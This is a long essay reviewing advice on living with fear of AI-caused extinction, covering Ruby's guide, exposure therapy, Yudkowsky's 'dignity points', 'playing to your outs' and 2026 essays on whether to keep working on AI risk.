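Ruby guesses that people who can't think about anything except doom, or who feel anxious about it all the time, have a mental health problem as well as a justified fear. He suggests they follow all his other advice "except harder" and add exposure and response prevention (ERP), a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). He says the exposure should be to painful feelings about doom and whatever provokes them.

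One commenter thought the guide sounded like OCD. They described someone who keeps explaining doom to themselves in slightly different ways, hoping that this time an insight will change how they feel. If too many other people act as though P(doom) is low, this person feels a moral duty to believe it is high for as many hours a day as possible, and has mental rituals for doing so. The commenter suggested exposure to the opposite belief, by spending one to five minutes privately making the best case that "p(doom) is close to 0, I was mistaken". They said that believing this for two minutes would do no harm, and that a therapist might start with an easier fear, such as spiders, if the person had one.

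In exposure and response prevention (ERP), a therapist and patient identify the patient's fears and the rituals the patient uses to relieve them. The patient then faces the fear without performing the ritual. For people whose rituals are entirely mental, the guideline from NICE, which advises England's health service on treatment, suggests exposure to the obsessive thoughts themselves while the patient refrains from mental rituals and other ways of neutralising the thoughts.

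By that standard, the right exposure depends on what the person fears. Someone who fears extinction and soothes themselves by searching for optimistic forecasts needs to face the thought that AI may kill everyone, as Ruby says, and to stop searching. Telling them that P(doom) is near zero would give them more of the reassurance that ERP tries to take away. But another person may fear being complacent, and rehearse the arguments for doom whenever they catch themselves relaxing. This person can't bear the thought "I was mistaken", so the commenter's exercise suits them, provided they don't rush to refute it afterwards. The exercise needn't break Ruby's rule about truth, since a person can entertain a thought for two minutes without adopting it.

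The charge doesn't fit Ruby very well, because he says he doesn't try to keep doom in mind at every moment. But it does show a gap in his advice, since he says what a fixated person should face but not which responses they should give up. For many such readers, the ritual will be looking itself, whether by refreshing the news, reading another thread, or recalculating their P(doom). Ruby's preference for erring on the side of looking too much is bad advice for them.

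### Peace, and whether to want it

Johannes Mayer's "Being at peace with Doom" puzzled Ruby more than any other essay he discusses in his companion post. Mayer reports contemplating doom one day without feeling bad. He had stopped wanting the doom to go away and stopped "grasping for straws of hope", and he says the craving and aversion then ceased. He hadn't pushed the thought away or redefined success, and his reasoning still aimed at preventing doom. He credits meditation, but admits that he hasn't explained how to do it and that the feeling may have been a fluke.

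Ruby recognises the part about letting feelings be. He wants to be at peace with his emotions, but he isn't sure that he wants to feel peaceful. The world is in a bad way, so it seems right to him to feel bad about it, and he wants relief to come only from things improving.

A commenter on Mayer's essay made a more practical case against too much peace. As a parent, they found "righteous fury" at people who gamble with everyone's lives healthy and motivating. They also thought outsiders tend to doubt someone who describes a catastrophe without showing anger, though they admitted that outrage encourages tribalism and biased thinking. Mayer replied that he trusts people less when they argue angrily. Ruby's account of emotions allows for both experiences. Anger may lead one person to organise a campaign and another to send insults, and the pause lets each of them check which they are about to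 do.

### Calming the body first

In "Here's the exit", a LessWrong post from late 2022, Valentine argues that a racing heart prepares the body to fight or flee a threat within minutes. If your heart races while you read at a desk, he says, your body is reacting to something that isn't there. He thinks many people on the forum use intense thinking about AI to cover up an older pain, much as an alcoholic uses drink. His remedy is to "land on Earth and get sober". When thoughts of AI come up, he suggests pausing to feel your feet and your breathing for a few seconds before carrying on. He advises doing this gently and in small amounts, because the pain can be overwhelming.

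Ruby thinks this comes closer than most of the essays to being a practical guide, but he doubts Valentine's further claim that people can't meaningfully help with AI until they have done it. Another reader went further, saying that people still coming to terms with their emotions have probably done almost all the good work in history. Valentine clarified that he didn't mean people must heal every trauma first, but he still saw basically no point in someone working on AI risk while caught in this particular pattern. One commenter suggested testing this by giving the same research problem to a group in "doom mode" and a group in "sober mode". Without such a test, Ruby's view seems more plausible, and it is easier to live by because people can start work while they are still afraid.

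Others disputed the point about minutes. One imagined being locked in a room with a five-digit combination lock and a few days before dying of thirst. Trying every code at one a second takes almost 28 hours, so the danger is real even though the next few minutes won't decide whether you survive. The best reply was that a pounding heart still wouldn't help you turn the dial. Valentine is right that the alarm doesn't help, but that doesn't mean it hides some older pain. Several readers said that his description didn't match their experience at all, and one stopped skimming the post because it made them feel so agitated and helpless. Another wished they had had it in 2018, when they were "spiraling really badly".

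### Declining to go mad

On 7 December 2025, Yudkowsky published a much brisker answer. As an author, he regards going mad as the world ends as a stock plot, and a dull one. He says he began refusing such roles at about nine, when he decided not to become the dramatic character that a lazy writer would make of a clever child. He also simply decides to stay sane. He compares this to how he gets out of bed: he pictures himself getting up, treats the picture as a plan, and lets it happen. Likewise, he refuses to rehearse any picture of himself falling apart. He thinks people who keep telling themselves that a breakdown would be natural are liable to make it their default.

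Yudkowsky is mostly talking about conduct, so his advice need not be a criticism of Ruby, who tells readers that feeling awful is appropriate and that some depression is normal. Yudkowsky says that a hot stove hurts your hand whatever you expect, and that suffering may be just as direct. A person can follow both men by letting themselves feel dread while choosing not to break down. Yudkowsky makes an exception for people whose brains are short of a neurotransmitter, and says that medication, if it fixes the problem, is probably quicker and more effective than clearer thinking.

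A reader objected that avoiding drama isn't enough. Someone whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on the world won't know what a sane life looks like if the world is about to end. One answer was "Stay still, die quietly", which is at least better than going crazy, though anyone with a better plan can follow that instead. The answer is a bleak joke, but it does separate two problems. Some people may be able to stay sane by deciding to, but they still have to find something to do.

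### Finding someone to talk to

All of these methods are for a person alone with their feelings, but the commenter with the two married friends wanted company. They had also tried talking to their parents, who were older and didn't understand AI.

Their fear of passing the dread on to a therapist is less warranted in late 2026. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) reports that therapists are hearing more about AI from their clients. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told *The New York Times* that she now regularly hears such fears, even from clients outside the technology industry, and that she had never seen an existential threat like this in her career. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, calls the feeling "techistential dread", a term that covers any worry about whether new technology will help or hurt people. These reports therefore don't show how many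 clients expect everyone to die.

Therapists may also have more to offer than the commenter feared. A clinician named Ryan, quoted in Futurism's *AI Anxiety*, tells clients that "this is still anxiety" and that therapists know how to work with it. She warns clients against avoidance, as Ruby does, and suggests getting to know AI better. Familiarity may calm someone who finds chatbots strange, but it won't reassure someone whose fear comes from following the research closely. That person can still get help with sleeplessness or panic from a therapist who has no view on superintelligence, just as a cancer patient can get it from a therapist who isn't an oncologist.

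## How can one live and work when success looks unlikely?

After making room for dread, the next step in Ruby's advice is to pursue whatever value is still available, which he thinks people should do whether or not the world is ending. He calls enjoying what is valuable now, such as a picnic, "harvesting", and preparing value to enjoy later "sowing". Work to prevent doom is mostly sowing.

Ruby gives three reasons to enjoy life now as well as work for the future, even if nearly all the value that could ever exist lies in the future. People need some fun and company to work well, so they would get less done for the future without them. The future may also never arrive, in which case what people have already enjoyed is all they will get. And someone who never enjoys anything may lose sight of what they are trying to save.

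Ruby thinks that a high P(doom) should in theory shift the balance towards the present, especially if nobody can do anything about it, but that in practice the balance depends mostly on how much each person needs in order to flourish. That is probably right about how to spend evenings and weekends, but larger choices depend much more on how soon AI might end the world. Someone deciding whether to spend ten years training as a surgeon has to consider whether the world will last long enough for them to practise.

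Ruby asks whether you would burn your last $1,000 because a fire had destroyed your other $999,000. Nobody would, and the analogy is a good answer to the feeling that nothing matters any more. But it mainly supports harvesting. Working on a nearly hopeless problem is more like putting the last $1,000 into a very risky venture, and Ruby needs a different argument to justify that.

### What a small chance is worth

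Ruby argues that the future could be so large that even a small chance of it is worth a great deal: "Small 'e' perhaps, but still enormously large 'v'." This is true, but it doesn't yet show that anyone should work toward that future, because it doesn't show that their work would improve the odds.

Whether your work is worth doing depends on how much it changes humanity's chance of survival. In an invented example, Ana thinks that chance is 5% and that her work would raise it by one in a million, to 5.0001%. Ben thinks the chance is 60% and that his work wouldn't change it. Only Ana has a reason to keep working, even though Ben's estimate is twelve times hers.

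Even if Ana counts only the eight billion or so people alive today, improving humanity's chance of survival by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, more than almost any other career could. If her work improved the chance by only one in a trillion, it would save less than a hundredth of a life, and the case for it would depend entirely on future generations. That case would also be hard to trust, since nobody can tell so small an improvement from an equally small harm.

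A large "v" magnifies harm as well. Suppose a bold plan has a 60% chance of raising the odds of survival by one in a million and a 40% chance of lowering them by two in a million. On average it lowers them by 0.2 in a million, an expected loss of 1,600 of the people now alive. So the size of the future doesn't justify ignoring Ruby's 2022 warnings against rash action, and it doesn't help in choosing between projects, because it multiplies the value of all of them equally.

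### Working where effort has traction

Ruby recommends working harder where there is a clear way to make progress. He pictures the chance of success as an S-shaped curve. On the steep middle part, he would work more and play less, but on the nearly flat part at the bottom he wouldn't sacrifice so much of the present.

On the logistic curve, the standard curve of this kind, the slope at a chance of success p is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.05 at 5%. The same small effort therefore raises the chance of success roughly five times as much at 50% as at 5%. Yudkowsky followed this rule himself. In his "Death With Dignity" post, he says he fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, burned himself out to some degree, and now takes some time off.

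The advice is therefore more demanding for less pessimistic readers. Someone who accepts Christiano's roughly even odds is on the steepest part of the curve, while Ruby, who puts doom at 90–95%, is near the bottom. But the curve is only an illustration, and it assumes that a given person's work moves the world equally far along it from any starting point. If almost nobody is working on a problem, one more person may move the world much further than usual.

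Ruby also passes on Habryka's idea of trading with yourself across possible worlds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that you have 20 spare hours a week and are equally likely to be in either of two worlds. An hour of work achieves ten units of good in the first world and one unit in the second. If you work ten hours in either case, you achieve 55 units on average. If you agree in advance to work all 20 hours in the first world and none in the second, you average 100 units and still get the same amount of rest on average.

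It makes sense in theory to work hard in worlds where you can get traction and spend your time on hobbies in the others, but nobody enforces this trade. You live in only one world, and a tired person has an incentive to conclude that it is one where work won't help. The trade works best for someone who decides beforehand what would count as traction, such as a job offer or a bill before parliament, and keeps to that definition.

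### Thinking for fun

Ruby also warns against spending all one's thought on urgent goals, an idea he takes from the essay "Please don't throw your mind away" by the LessWrong writer Tsvi. The essay is mostly a dialogue with a newcomer who wants to help with alignment. The newcomer loves animal behaviour and has a theory about why an octopus in a video made a strange swirling movement, but has stopped thinking about such things because they are trying to learn machine learning.

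Tsvi worries that urgency often produces fake thinking, such as rehearsing arguments from a blog post. He thinks even real thinking, when aimed at a goal, tends to crowd out playful thinking, which needs no justification. He wants to protect play mainly because life is worse without it, but he also argues that it makes people better thinkers. By following what seems fun, they find things worth investigating that they couldn't have justified in advance, and questions that other people aren't asking. He likes to stare at a mathematical object until it looks strange, then turn it upside down or combine it with something else, and finds that he can use the idea more widely afterwards.

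When the newcomer promises to have more fun with mathematics because it will help them learn, Tsvi groans. A six-year-old doesn't play to reduce the risk of extinction, and Tsvi thinks adults who play for that reason will miss the point of playing.

Tsvi's case for play rests on experience and plausible reasoning, and no trial has tested it. It also depends on timelines more than Ruby acknowledges. Tsvi calls play a long-term investment in deep understanding, and he doubts that powerful AI is coming very soon. Someone who expects it in 2027 has much less time to benefit from that investment. For them, the better argument is that life is worse without play, and a short future makes that argument stronger.

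### Space for miracles

Ruby describes his own work as "creating space for miracles". He thinks it probably won't help, but if one of his assumptions is wrong, or humanity is luckier than it deserves, he wants people to be able to take advantage. Training researchers, for example, doesn't solve alignment, but if someone finds a promising method, it will matter whether people are ready to develop it.

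Ruby also asks how a good person would live in such times, and he can't imagine one retiring to the countryside. He isn't certain enough of doom for that. He thinks consequences ultimately determine what is virtuous, but that human brains handle virtues more easily than calculations. He would find satisfaction in having lived well, and giving up would feel worse than fighting. When his wife had cancer, he did many things so that, if she died, he wouldn't later think of something he had failed to try. She recovered and was fine five years later.

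This way of thinking risks turning the question into whether Ruby is a good person. In his 2025 essay on sanity, Yudkowsky describes someone who believed they were about to build a general AI, then agonised over having almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky rolled his eyes because they had found "a new way of being the story's subject". Ruby mostly avoids this by treating virtue as a shortcut to good consequences. But then a good person's duty to keep trying depends on whether trying helps. If a particular person can't affect the odds, a good life in the countryside may be perfectly virtuous.

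On the best reading, Ruby can rely on miracles and still refuse to take comfort in "there's a chance" because he treats the chance as a reason to act, but not to feel better. A 5% chance can justify a day's work without making the other 95% any less awful. He would break his own rule only if the work led him to believe the chance was higher than it is.

One commenter on the guide argued that people need hope to act, calling it "literally the prerequisite for action", and that depressed people collapse because they see none. The commenter cited Viktor Frankl, the psychiatrist who wrote about surviving Nazi concentration camps. But the quoted passages are about keeping one's inner freedom and choosing one's attitude, which a prisoner can do without expecting to be freed. The commenter ended with a Zen monk who restores his rock garden the day after a storm. That example supports Ruby more than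 the commenter, because the monk goes back to work without any assurance that the next storm will spare the garden. People also nurse dying relatives with great energy, though they do need to believe that what they do makes some difference.

Research on climate change supports this narrower claim. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) pooled 46 quantitative studies of hope and engagement with climate change. People were more engaged if they felt hopeful about being able to act (a correlation of 0.40), and less engaged, by the same amount, if their hope came from thinking that climate change wasn't a problem. Ruby rejects this second, comfortable kind of hope.

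The correlations don't show that hope causes action, since acting may also make people hopeful. When researchers tried to raise people's hope, engagement rose by only 0.08 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average person from ahead of 50% of the comparison group to ahead of about 53%.

### Can people work hard on a long shot?

Ruby remembers Yudkowsky claiming, on Facebook or Twitter, that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. Neither of them offers this as a finding, but Ruby still worries about it. He suspects that some people who say their chance of success is 3% feel in their gut that it is much higher, and depend on that feeling to keep going.

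*Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* describes the psychologist Jack Brehm's motivational intensity theory, in which people try harder as a task gets harder, so long as success seems possible and worth the effort. Once it doesn't, their effort drops sharply. The most effort they will make depends on how important success is to them. This suggests that people can work hard on a very difficult task if enough depends on it, and that the main danger is coming to see it as impossible. But the theory is about how hard a task seems, which isn't quite the same as the odds of success, and it doesn't predict who can keep going for ten years.

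*MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* lists three ways to overcome the resulting paralysis. You can change your psychology so that a low chance of success doesn't discourage you, which is ideal but hard. You can change your beliefs and tell yourself that survival is more likely than it is. Or you can change your goal to something you can achieve. Ruby forbids changing your beliefs this way, and the best-known essays on motivation mostly disagree about changing your goal.

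### Dignity points

Yudkowsky proposed a different goal, which was to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Survival looked so unlikely to him that doubling the chance would only take it "from 0% to 0%", and he thought few people could stay motivated by that. He measured dignity by the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of doom, and each doubling of the odds earns one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% earns about one bit, because the odds go from 1:99 to 1:49. Raising it from 50% to 67% also earns about one bit, because the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, even though the chance rises by 17 percentage points instead of one.

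Measuring progress in log odds makes work feel worthwhile even when the chance of survival is very low, but it can mislead people who apply it literally. A commenter compared a sure 0.5% chance of survival with a coin flip between 0.1% and 1%. The coin flip gives a higher overall chance, 0.55%, but worse average log odds. Someone replied that log odds are meant for the short term, when people expect many more opportunities to multiply a small chance, and that in the long run one should care about the probability itself.

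The post is also meant to keep people from planning for a world they don't live in. Someone with a clever scheme may assume that a convenient falsehood is true, because otherwise everyone is doomed anyway. Yudkowsky answers that people never stop at one such assumption. After three that are each 20% likely, they are planning for a world with less than a 1% chance of being real. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because people kept facing the real situation and were ready when something unexpectedly went well. Ruby's "space for miracles" is much the same idea, and he says that dignity "basically works for me". He adds that if the 70% remark is true, dignity has the advantage that a plan to earn a dignity point can be quite likely to work, so people don't need to fool themselves about survival.

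### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish found Yudkowsky's phrase "dying with dignity" depressing. When he searched for it, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he proposes "playing to your outs", an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing to limit the damage, so they should work out which unlikely draws could still win the game and play as though one of them is coming. Ladish thinks this leads to the same strategy as Yudkowsky's but keeps people's attention on winning, and he believes they can be hopeful while knowing the odds are bad.

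Commenters objected that a Magic player knows which cards are left in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. One out may be that the situation is less dire than it looks, and a desperate gamble could ruin that chance. Another commenter pictured a hundred people each playing to their own outs and getting in one another's way. Ladish replied that he didn't know of any outs yet and was working on things they might require. He worried more about people not trying to make good plans at all, and said a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

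Ruby thinks the essay is mostly fine, but he fears that this mindset leads more easily to fantasy. He also thinks it encourages people to look for complete plans for victory when they would do better to make partial improvements, such as understanding models' inner workings somewhat better. A Magic player who reviewed his draft said that playing to your outs might mean relying on a 10% event followed by an independent 30% one, which works 3% of the time. Ruby suspects that people who stay motivated have really changed their goal to playing as well as possible, which is the same as aiming for dignity.

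The objection about unknown outs seems decisive against using Ladish's rule to choose a plan, but it doesn't refute his complaint about morale. One reader of the essays on coping wrote that they resented MIRI's "declarations of defeat", envied their wife for knowing nothing about the subject, and intended to leave LessWrong for good.

The alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout also rejected dignity points. He imagines his mother starving in a locked vault that he probably can't open. He would look for a way to open the door, and he thinks this would lead him to better plans than looking for dignified ones. If you aim only to try your best, he warns, you can easily convince yourself that you have. He wants people to spend the time they have left growing stronger, building institutions and enjoying one another's company, partly because good plans look much the same in a doomed world as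 in a hopeful one.

Ruby agrees with much of this but dislikes the "pep talk". It feels like denial to him, and he would tell anyone who thinks this way to sit with their estimate of doom for a while before returning to work. This may be unfair to TurnTrout, who accepts the grim odds and says people can feel strong without believing the future will go well. A better objection is that the vault analogy is too simple, because you can see whether a door has opened, but someone doing alignment research or lobbying may never learn whether they helped. They need some way to judge partial progress.

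### Doing one's best

Duncan Sabien goes further than Yudkowsky in changing the goal. In *A Way To Be Okay* (2023), he describes telling unhappy middle-school students not to put their "victory conditions" inside someone else's head, for example by waiting for a stubborn parent to admit to being unfair. He applies the same advice to doom. He can't control whether humanity survives, so he judges himself by whether he did the best he could with what he had. He finds some appeal in a theory that people are only okay if they have a plan they expect to work, and doing his best is a plan he can expect to carry out.

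Sabien's spouse, Logan Strohl, commented on *A Way To Be Okay* that their rough takeaway from it seemed "pretty self deceptive". Ruby really likes the essay but shares some of this concern. He doesn't think doom should change what a person values, and says redefining victory because you can't win might be self-deception.

The charge fails because Sabien still wants humanity to survive. He says its end would be a huge and traumatic tragedy, and he changes only how he judges himself. TurnTrout's warning is the bigger problem, because it is easy to tell yourself "I did my best". Sabien later wrote that he thought he was "actually just wrong" and that people should be potential "Knights of Infinite Resignation". The phrase comes from Kierkegaard, whose knight gives up all expectation of having what he loves most but goes on loving it. Ruby's own position is similar.

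Ruby recommends a companion essay by Gretta Duleba, which he says makes the same main points as his guide in less depth. She advises people to set aside time to grieve for the future they expected, then return to things they can control. She counsels people on relationships and sex, and she gives readers permission to do work that has nothing to do with preventing doom. She also suggests that they mix work and play evenly from now on, so that they don't wait decades for a reward that may not come. Her permission is useful for the many people who, like Ben, can't change the odds, because Ruby's question about what a good person would do can make them feel that they are failing.

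### Answers from 2026

As AI timelines shortened, more people wrote about how to live with very little time left. *Dying with Whimsy* (2026) is by someone who expects AI to transform the world within one to four years and puts the chance of doom at 50:50. They recommend doing whatever useful work you can find, even if it feels marginal, and taking a real break if you might be burnt out. They used to believe strongly in delaying gratification but now think it a waste to live mainly that way, so they encourage readers to take the trip, sing karaoke and wear cat ears. They advise against anything physically dangerous, because things might still turn out fine.

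This is a cheerful argument for harvesting, and most of it would be good advice even if the world weren't ending. The advice to spend money needs more care. If the odds of doom are even, someone who spends all their savings has a 50% chance of surviving without them, and might need them. One commenter worried that talking as though doom were nearly certain is counterproductive, and wanted people to stay effective whatever they think of the odds.

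In *Giving Up on Saving the World*, Gordon Seidoh Worley (2026) appears to reach the conclusion that Ruby rejects. He decided to save the world from superintelligence in the summer of 2001, when he was 19 and discussing AI with Yudkowsky online. For years he worked on the problem on nights and weekends, and in 2026 he finished a philosophy book meant to help others work on it. Then he suffered his fourth concussion and took on a larger role at a job unrelated to AI risk. He had also come to think that the most useful work had moved to policy and politics, which he had long avoided.

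His more general reason is that, except in very rare cases, no one person saves the world. Many people acting together protected the ozone layer, reduced acid rain and fixed the millennium computer bug. So he has stopped trying to save the world on his own, but still thinks people can save it. He writes to and phones his representatives, and intends to keep contributing.

Worley is still trying, as Ruby asks good people to do. He does so with less of his life and without the leading role, but he has not retired to the countryside. His reasons are also the right kind, since they concern how much he himself can now change. He might have drawn the opposite conclusion and learned to do politics, but his injury and demanding job are good reasons to leave that to others.

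Vladimir Nesov replied that if nothing he can do matters, then giving up doesn't matter either, so he may as well keep taking steps in the right direction. This argument works only if the steps take little time or effort. A parent who can't affect the odds of doom can still make a child's evening better, and an hour spent on useless steps leaves less time for that. Nesov partly allows for this by distinguishing full-time work from effort that continues in the background.

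Two weeks after Worley's essay, nonplus (2026) described feeling like a man in a boat pushing at a huge tanker with a stick, in *I won't be able to avert catastrophe*. Nonplus doesn't feel responsible for making things go well and doesn't want anyone to be crushed by that burden. The writer is angry and grieves for the children they may never have, but is also grateful for crisp sheets and the smell of frying onions. They expect their efforts to make no decisive difference, but they want to make a serious effort anyway.
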